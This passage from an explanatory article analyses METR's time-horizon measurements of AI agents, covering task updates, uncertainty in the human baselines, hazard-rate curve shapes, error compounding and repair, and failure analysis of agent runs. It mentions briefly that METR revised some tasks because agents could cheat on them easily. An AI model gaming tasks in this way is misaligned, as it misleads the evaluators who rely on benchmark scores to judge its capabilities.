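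Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. That seems a better guide to how much an agent has to keep in mind, but it would be even harder to measure, because few companies will pay a whole team to repeat a project for a benchmark.

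### Raising the ceiling

METR's original chart of March 2025 used about 170 tasks and covered models released since 2019. It showed that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* updated the task collection and replaced the software for running it. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or an agent could cheat on them easily. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

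GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves hadn't changed. Because older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones. It also found that the new software alone had an effect. On the old tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164, though both changes were well within the intervals.

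The new collection soon became too easy. In March METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. It had just corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less.

METR's tasks gave only a rough estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the two ends of that interval are more than a year of progress apart. The collection had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time but only four reliably.

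On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When an agent succeeds on more than half of even the longest tasks, its curve crosses 50% at a task length longer than any in the data. The estimate then depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few very long tasks.

METR's update of November 20, 2026 added much longer tasks, of up to 200 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. That rate means tenfold growth in a year, but the interval allows anything from about fivefold to about fiftyfold. Both January estimates, 131 days (4.3 months) and 89 days (2.9 months), fall inside that interval, so the update is not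 evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

A doubling time also describes past progress more reliably than it predicts future progress. Moss fitted four statistical models to the January data, and they fitted about equally well. They gave similar estimates of past progress but widely different forecasts. METR's own 2025 comparison favoured exponential growth over linear or hyperbolic growth, and METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, but neither finding shows how long the trend will last.

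### Uncertain human times

The November collection has few formal human baselines because timing people on long tasks takes so many hours. Four attempts at one 200-hour task would take 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. Even in January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

METR's curve treats each human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, carries the uncertainty in these times through to the horizons. Random uncertainty widens the intervals around the horizons by only 14%. A systematic error would matter much more. If METR's estimates were all too high or all too low by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's original figure could then be anywhere from one hour to more than five.

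Leaving out failed attempts also affects the results. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes longer than an estimate based only on successful attempts. Including failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had already conceded that this would raise its estimates of task length, but it excludes failures because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. It had also noted that using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would raise average times by about 25%.

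Other choices probably make the human times longer. METR's testers see each task for the first time, so they are probably slower than someone who works with the same code every day, and top engineers would be faster still. METR suggests treating a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. An employer comparing an agent with experienced staff can therefore expect a shorter horizon.

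The doubling time is much less affected, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If all human times are too low by the same factor, every agent's horizon is too low by that factor, and the rate of growth stays the same. The doubling time changes only if the error depends on the length of the task. A horizon that grows from one minute to 17 hours doubles about ten times. If the 17-hour task really takes 34 hours and the error shrinks steadily for shorter tasks, the horizon doubles about eleven times in the same period, and the doubling time falls by about 9%.

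This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, who would finish them faster than others could. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data. METR reports a related worry from its researcher Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines, so errors in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. On this evidence, the general trend is fairly secure, but the horizon of any one agent could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The newest horizons are probably the least certain, because they depend on longer tasks with fewer baselines.

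### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the formula's log₂(t) with a flexible curve that could rise quickly in some places and slowly in others, but had the same shape for every model.

The resulting curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for these models than a 3-minute one. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. If an agent succeeds on about 80% of tasks throughout the flat stretch, a very small change in ability could move its 80% horizon from 3 minutes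 to 25.

To check that this wasn't an accident of the data, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted the curve to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Their two new statistical models beat the best version of METR's method on all 12 scores they used. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so this criticism barely changes the recent part of the chart.

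METR had said in January that a flexible curve would be better, but gave several reasons for not using one, including the small number of tasks, the wish for an easily understood method, and the roughly 300,000 curves it has to fit for each analysis. METR later tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each model, but the predictions didn't improve. Sharing one curve among all the models seems to have improved them, because it leaves far fewer values to estimate.

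Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on these tasks without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, so the chart may be a better record of ability than of human time. The two researchers don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising at the same rate for tasks that take humans more than a day. If difficulty levels off again over some range of those tasks, progress would look much faster than it is.

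Human time also leaves out much of what determines success. The researchers calculate that if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on task length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs at a task would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5 always solved some tasks close to its time horizon and never solved others.

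### Clean tasks and messy work

For employers, the most important objection is that METR's tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. The instructions are complete, the agent doesn't have to consult anyone, and a program can check whether the result is right. METR agrees that this limits what the horizon means. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically.

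Training may widen the difference. Developers can train a model through trial and error on any task that can be checked automatically, and METR notes that they do this on a large scale. A benchmark would have to be more realistic than those training tasks to avoid overstating performance on real work, which is hard to achieve.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes in those tasks. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a reasonable proxy for the time a human needs, and METR's researcher doesn't know why there was no correlation.

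The November update tested some work that is hard to check. Kinniment and colleagues report weaker results on costlier tasks and on work that requires judgment without fast feedback. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the staff considered none of them useful. However, METR rated the designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

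Epoch AI, the research group that produces the capability index mentioned earlier, tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them top the index.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares METR-style horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use agents. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

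These ratios need some care. For METR's side of the comparison, Naam used horizons that others had extrapolated from the models' scores on Epoch's index, not ones METR had measured, so any error in the conversion affects the ratio. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, which Naam lists among the objections to the comparison.

The GPT-5 curve worked out above shows how large that effect can be. Suppose 15% of the requests at a company are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent then has to complete 94% of the possible ones. That shortens GPT-5's 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than five, but its 50% horizon only from 137 minutes to 88. If 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. A small share of impossible requests could therefore explain a fivefold gap, but is less likely to explain a gap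 of 33 or 41 times on its own, so Naam is probably right that METR's chart gives too optimistic a picture of everyday work at high success rates.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

The most detailed figures on agents in real research work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on November 18. It covers tasks that OpenAI researchers gave to agents as part of their jobs. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 23% unaided in March and 46% in October.

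This is far below what METR's chart suggests. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a curve as steep as GPT-5's would complete a three-hour METR task about 89% of the time. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, and people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

The rates of improvement look more alike. A rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% raises the odds of success from 0.30 to 0.85, and the logarithm of the odds by about 1.05. Dividing by GPT-5's slope of 0.565 gives almost 1.9 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one every 3.8 months. METR's own figure is 3.6 months. This calculation is rough because nobody has shown that success in OpenAI's work falls with task length as it does on METR's tasks, and a steeper curve would imply slower growth. Naam, however, concludes that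 OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. The average success rate therefore depends on the mix of work researchers delegate, which can change as agents improve.

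Suppose that researchers delegate only these two kinds of work and that 60% of the tasks are monitoring. Over the next few months, agents get better at both, so the researchers trust them with more coding:

| | Share that is monitoring | Success at monitoring | Success at coding | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 79% | 25% | 57% |
| After | 30% | 89% | 35% | 51% |

The agents have improved by 10 percentage points at both kinds of work, yet the overall success rate has fallen by 6 points. The success rate can also rise while the agents stay the same, if researchers learn what agents are bad at and stop asking for it, or if users gain experience and give clearer instructions.

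OpenAI looked only at tasks of two to four hours, so a shift towards longer tasks can't distort the trend, but a shift towards harder tasks of the same length still could. *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier OpenAI post in the same series, reports that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. If that also applies to the two-to-four-hour tasks, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved.

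OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving October's agents a sample of March's requests, with the original instructions and files. It would have to choose the sample at random from everything researchers delegated in March, including requests they later abandoned.

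## How the chance of failure changes as tasks get longer

A time horizon is one point on the curve of success rate against task length, so predicting an agent's success at other lengths requires an assumption about how the risk of failure builds up. In the simplest model, a task has *n* steps, each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, and one failed step ruins the task. The chance of success is then *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

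By the same formula, success falls to a chosen rate *s* after ln(s) / ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, success falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.5% this takes 138 steps, and at 99.9% it takes 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that because of this, progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly. They treat the formula only as an illustration, because it assumes that accuracy never changes during a task and the model never corrects a mistake.

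### Ord's half-life

The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next stretch of work, given no failure so far. In the pⁿ model it is the same at every step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's tasks, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. If the hazard is constant, success halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount, as with radioactive decay:

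success = 2^(−t / T50)

Here *t* is the task's length and T50 is the agent's 50% horizon, which acts as its half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

The horizon for any success rate *s* is T50 × ln(s) / ln(0.5), where T50 is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32 of T50, or about a third, which fits with three stretches at 80% each giving 0.8³, or 51%. The 99% horizon is about 1/70 of T50.

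Ord's curve fitted METR's early results roughly as well as METR's own when judged by eye, and it used one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took this as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. But Ord also called for a proper statistical test.

GPT-5's published horizons don't fit a constant hazard well. Its 50% horizon was 137 minutes, which would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was therefore 0.18 instead of 0.32. This one agent isn't enough to rule out a constant hazard, because METR's 95% interval for the 80% horizon, as given in the forum thread by tdko, ran from 8 to 65 minutes, which includes 44. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's essay, had a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered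 within the margin of error.

Human results were further from the model. People succeeded on about half of METR's 90-minute tasks. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so a constant hazard would leave 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, yet people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

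### Three curves through the same two points

The usual next step in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies time to failure, is the Weibull curve. It adds a shape parameter *k*:

success = 2^(−(t / T50)^k)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's formula. The hazard falls as *t* grows if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. For GPT-5, (25/137)^k must equal 0.32, so *k* is about 0.67. The hazard is then proportional to t^(−1/3), which makes it half as high at minute 80 as at minute 10.

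Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For humans it was about 0.37, which predicts a 22% success rate on the twelve-hour tasks, matching what people achieved. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the hazard probably isn't constant. The consistency across models persuaded Ord. The better fit alone would not have been decisive, because a more flexible curve always fits at least as well.

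METR's logistic curve for GPT-5 also implies a falling hazard, though people rarely describe it that way. All three curves below have a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, and the Weibull and logistic curves also share the 80% horizon of 25 minutes:

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.67 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 44 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| 90% horizon | 21 min | 8 min | 9 min |
| 99% horizon | 2 min | 14 seconds | 29 seconds |
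| Success on an 8-hour task | 9% | 20% | 26% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 0.0005% | 0.9% | 9% |

The Weibull and logistic curves are nearly indistinguishable between 50% and 90%, where most of the evidence is, but they differ by a factor of two at 99% and a factor of ten on a 40-hour task. Neither fits the data clearly better. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fit better for seven models and the logistic for the other seven. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested about a dozen methods by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The Weibull and logistic curves did about equally well. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, which fits Ord's observation that the Weibull shape has hardly changed as models have improved.

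Ord reports a much larger gap at 99%, where the Weibull horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. This is probably because Hamilton fitted each curve separately to all the results instead of forcing both through the same two points, and a small disagreement at 80% becomes a large one at 99%. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because its mechanism seems more plausible, but considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain, which seems right. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

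The logistic curve allows for almost no failures on very short tasks, so even a few flatten the whole curve and distort the horizon estimates. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. As one remedy, METR tried capping success at 99.5%, since people also make occasional slips on trivial work. Applying that cap to GPT-5's logistic curve cuts the model's 99% horizon from 29 seconds to about 12 and leaves it with no 99.9% horizon.

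The choice of curve matters less for forecasts of when high reliability will arrive. If all horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's latest estimate suggests, GPT-5's 99% horizon is 22 months behind its 50% horizon on the constant-hazard curve, 29 months on the logistic curve and 33 months on the Weibull curve. An eightfold difference in the 99% horizon is only three doublings, or about 11 months. However, nobody has measured whether 99% horizons grow at the same rate as 50% horizons.

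### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

Hamilton reads the falling hazard as a sign that agents don't accumulate errors and even improve as they go. METR's data can't show this, because they record whether a run succeeded but not when it went wrong. The hazard here comes from comparing short tasks with different, longer tasks, so it can fall even if no agent becomes more reliable during a run.

Suppose an agent's hazard is constant on every task, but half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 35 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 22 hours. At a length of 25 minutes, the agent completes 61% of the hard tasks and 99% of the easy ones, or 80% overall. At 137 minutes, it completes 7% and 93%, or 50% overall. These two lengths match GPT-5's published 80% and 50% horizons, even though the hazard doesn't fall during any task.

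Averaged over all the tasks, the agent's hazard starts at about 1% per minute. By minute 137 it is below 0.2%, because most attempts at hard tasks have already failed and nearly all the attempts still running are at easy ones. This mixture also gives a fourth estimate of the 99% horizon, about one minute, and a 39% success rate on eight-hour tasks, well above any figure in the table. Ord's original essay had raised the possibility that the hazard might fall for this reason, both for tasks of unequal difficulty and for the human results, which pool people of different ability.

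METR's tasks are probably such a mixture, since GPT-5 always solved some tasks near its horizon and never solved others. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimates that, among tasks that take humans the same time, one that is a standard deviation harder than average is as hard for AI models as an average task 4.7 times as long. Some of that variation comes from errors in the human times.

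Those errors also flatten the curve. If an agent fails a task that is listed at 20 minutes but really takes two hours, it looks like a surprising failure on a short task. METR found that about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. A rough correction for this noise lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 76. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from 0.10 to 0.17, closer to the 0.32 expected from a constant hazard. METR warns against relying on the exact figures because the method extrapolates from the effect of adding more noise.

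So the falling hazard accurately describes success across METR's tasks, and researchers should use it to predict success on a new task from the same collection. But it gives almost no evidence about what happens inside a run, and researchers have to watch individual steps to learn that.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so that any errors would come from carrying it out. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

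Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

To find out why accuracy fell as the conversation went on, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers. When they made all of those answers correct, any remaining decline had to come from the conversation's length. They then made some of the answers wrong, keeping the length the same, to measure the effect of errors separately. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly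 will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Larger models lost less accuracy as tasks got longer. With a correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, but wrong answers in the history still made them worse. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering had stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Most leading agents now reason before they act, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem than it was.

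Earlier mistakes may still lead to later ones in messier work. Sinha and colleagues searched a published set of annotated failures for runs in which an agent kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They found this in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These counts depend on the researchers' own reading of the annotations, and an agent can also repeat a mistake because it can't find an alternative.

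A formula for a rising hazard comes from Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their main test asks a model to rearrange a list by swapping neighbouring items, without tools, so it has to keep track of the exact order in its reasoning. They assume that the error rate at step *d* is ε₀ + gd, where ε₀ is the starting rate and *g* is how much it grows per step. Adding up the errors gives an upper limit on the chance of an error-free run:

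exp(−ε₀d − gd²/2)

Setting this equal to the required success rate and solving for *d* gives the number of steps called the deterministic horizon. The paper's values for GPT-4o are a starting error rate of 2% and growth of 0.1 percentage points per step, so the error rate roughly doubles by step 22. The horizon is 22.3 steps for a required success rate of 50% and 2.4 steps for 95%. With a constant error rate of 2%, the horizons would be 34.7 and 2.6 steps.

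Compared with a constant hazard, a rising hazard therefore reduces success more on long tasks than on short ones. The Weibull curve for GPT-5 shows the opposite pattern. Under this formula, GPT-4o's 80% horizon is 9.1 steps, or 0.41 of its 50% horizon. The same ratio is 0.32 for a constant hazard and 0.18 for GPT-5 on METR's tasks.

The formula fits the results well, but Guo and colleagues chose its values to match GPT-4o's accuracy at different depths and didn't measure the error rate at each step. Longer puzzles may also be harder to plan, which would look the same as a rising error rate. The proposed explanation is that the model's attention spreads over more and more text, but the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. The rest would have to come from a decline the researchers didn't measure.

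The result also applies only to tasks that require tracking an exact state, and an agent can often use a program for these. On puzzles deeper than 20 steps, the twelve models solved 17–42% by reasoning alone and 76–94% with access to an exact solver. The deterministic horizon is a reason to let an agent run code, but it is weak evidence of how long an agent that already runs code can work.

The hazard can rise within runs and still fall across METR's tasks, because mixing tasks of very different difficulty can make the combined hazard fall even if it rises on each task.

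### Noticing and repairing mistakes

In the pⁿ model, any error makes the whole task fail, but real agents can correct some of their errors, for example by running a test, seeing it fail and fixing the code. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but immediately repairs nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. Its chance of completing 100 steps is then 90%, compared with 37% if it repaired none.

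Repair usually takes a while, and a slightly fuller model allows for this. Suppose the agent goes off course on 1% of steps, and at each step while off course it has a 10% chance of noticing and getting back. The share of time it spends on course settles at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or 91%, and stays there however long the task is. Success no longer tends to zero. But some errors, such as a payment to the wrong person, can't be undone. If one error in ten is permanent, success declines again, though slowly:

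| Steps | No repair | All errors repairable | One error in ten permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% | 37% |

All three agents make errors at the same rate while on course, and they have similar success rates on ten-step tasks. At 1,000 steps, one almost always fails and another almost always succeeds. Per-step accuracy on short tasks therefore poorly predicts success on long ones unless the tester also knows how often the agent repairs its errors and how many are permanent.

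Repair also makes the hazard fall as a task goes on. Most of the loss in the middle column happens in the first few dozen steps, after which longer tasks are hardly riskier. Ord suggested that people's success rates might decline more slowly on long tasks because people are better at correcting earlier failures, and this model shows how that would work. METR's data aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

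How often agents repair errors depends heavily on what they can check. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. Sinha and colleagues saw something similar when they told models to recheck the running total at every turn. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, then ran out of context sooner because checking used many tokens. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

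A failing software test gives an agent the outside information it needs. In the Alex Turner run described earlier, the agent got no such signal, because silence looked the same as a slow reply.

### Nine models on tasks of up to 32 steps

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to measure the whole curve directly. The study covers nine models, from the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, along with small commercial models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. It uses five lengths, from 2 to 32 steps, and four families of artificial tasks that a program can check exactly:

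- In Ledger, the model keeps several account balances up to date through a series of transactions.
- In Refchain, it follows the value of one variable through a series of assignments, among distractions.
- In Cipher, it applies a series of edits to a short piece of text.
- In ToolQA, it follows a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link to find out where the next one is.

Mittal analysed 10,664 runs and compared three shapes for the decline in success as tasks get longer, in each of 36 combinations of model and task family. The geometric shape, which is the pⁿ model, fitted best in 28. The other eight followed a threshold or cliff, where success stayed near-perfect up to some length and then fell suddenly. Mittal concludes that agents "rot geometrically" and that any per-step reliability below 100% guarantees eventual collapse.

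ToolQA, the only family in which the model chooses its own tool calls, gives reason to doubt this. With a constant hazard, doubling the length should square the success rate. The last column applies that rule to the results at 8 steps:

| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, if the hazard were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 44% |
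| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

The success rates of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B fell much faster than the rule predicts. Every rate in the ToolQA results is a multiple of 1/15, so each probably comes from 15 runs. The 95% interval for Qwen2.5-72B's 13% would then be about 4% to 38%, still far below 75%. The small Qwen2.5-7B solved every two-step task, 7% of the four-step tasks and 33% of the 16-step tasks, a pattern that steadily accumulating errors can't explain. Formatting may be part of the problem, because 21% of all runs included output that the harness couldn't read as a valid action, and this became more common as tasks grew longer.

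Mittal also reports that the hazard rises within a run, because the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This conclusion depends on how steps are scored. If a step counts as correct only when the running state is still right, and agents rarely recover from errors, the share of correct steps must fall even with a constant hazard. Runs would then have been more likely to go wrong early than late, since 42% of steps were already wrong in the first third and that share rose by only 14 percentage points by the last. If a step instead counts as correct whenever the latest update is right, as in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, the decline suggests a rising error rate.

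The study's projections to real benchmarks have a related problem. Mittal gives an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks, but 0.61⁸ is only 2% and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is effectively zero. The published figures make sense if Mittal raised each combination's own reliability to the required power and then averaged the results. A minority of combinations with reliability close to 100% would then account for nearly all the success at 100 steps, and the slow decline from 42% to 24% would again come from mixing easy and hard tasks.

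### Step count or context length?

A longer task usually means more steps and more text for the model to keep track of. Mittal tried to separate the two by giving models the same operations in three ways. In the *natural* version, each operation arrived in its own turn and the model had the full history. The *compressed* version had the same number of turns, but the model received only a carried-over state and the most recent part of the history. In the *padded* version, all the operations arrived in a single turn.

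Success was highest in the natural version at every length. Each doubling of length multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 in the natural version, 0.50 in the compressed version and 0.67 in the padded version. The difference between natural and compressed is far too large to be chance, but the difference between natural and padded is not statistically significant. Mittal argues that the number of steps must cause the decline, because shortening the context lowered success, when it should have raised it if long contexts were the cause.

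In the padded version, success fell at about the same rate even though all the operations were in one turn, so the back-and-forth of a conversation probably isn't what makes longer tasks harder. But a list of 32 operations is also longer than a list of two, so this result doesn't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of longer text.

The compressed version shortened the text by removing information, so the model could no longer look back to find an error in the state it carried over. Compression could therefore hurt performance even if long contexts do too, as long as the harm from losing information outweighs the benefit of a shorter text.

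Other experiments show that the effect of shortening the context depends on what the harness removes. Sinha and colleagues also limited a model to its most recent turns, which markedly improved its performance. In their task the latest total contains everything the model needs, so dropping older turns removed old mistakes and little useful information. Guo and colleagues cut Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 and saw no change in its deterministic horizon. This result is weaker evidence than it appears because the model's reasoning was much shorter than 8,000 tokens, so the cut removed only unused space.

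Mittal's warning against crude truncation is sound, at least for work in which the agent may need to look back. The broader claim that context length doesn't matter goes beyond the evidence. Thirty-two short operations fill little of a modern context window, so the study can't show what happens in a run of several hundred thousand tokens. The study also tried the three versions only on Ledger, Refchain and Cipher, not on ToolQA, where the collapse was worst.

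A cleaner test would add different amounts of irrelevant text while keeping the operations and useful information the same. A second set of runs would vary the number of operations and use filler to keep the total length constant. The experiment with corrected histories comes closest so far, because it lengthens the conversation without letting mistakes build up. In that test, length alone still hurt the smaller models at turn 100 but hardly affected the largest.

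## Finding the point in a run where an agent loses track

Success rates show how often agents fail at each task length, but not when the failed runs went wrong. A run that goes wrong at step 2 gets the same "fail" as one that goes wrong at step 200, and Chen and colleagues argue that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer. To find where an agent lost track, someone has to examine the record of its steps.

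*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 the agent had committed to the wrong folder, and it spent the next 16 steps writing pages there. At step 23, the version-control program Git finally reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

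Zhao and colleagues identify three events in a failed run like this one. The *decisive error* is the mistake that determines the eventual failure (step 2). *Lock-in* is the point after which the agent never correctly recovers (step 6). The *first visible sign* is the point when the trajectory first shows that something is wrong (step 23). Any of these could reasonably be called the point where the agent lost track, and the first and last are 21 steps apart.

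### Four measures for longer tasks

Reading trajectories is slow, so some researchers calculate statistics from them instead. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou of Northern Kentucky University propose four measures of how agents behave as tasks get longer, including one intended to identify when a meltdown occurs. Their 396 tasks are divided equally among software, web research and document processing. The tasks are also grouped by how long they would take a person: up to 5 minutes, 5–30 minutes, 30–120 minutes, and two hours or more. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed runs.

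The *reliability decay curve* plots pass^k for each band of task length, although the published curves show pass@1. In the simpler harness, average pass@1 was 76.3% on the shortest tasks, then 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% in the next three bands. Results on short tasks sometimes didn't predict results on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks (74.7% and 75.8%), but on the longest Llama scored 54.5% and Qwen3 scored 34.3%.

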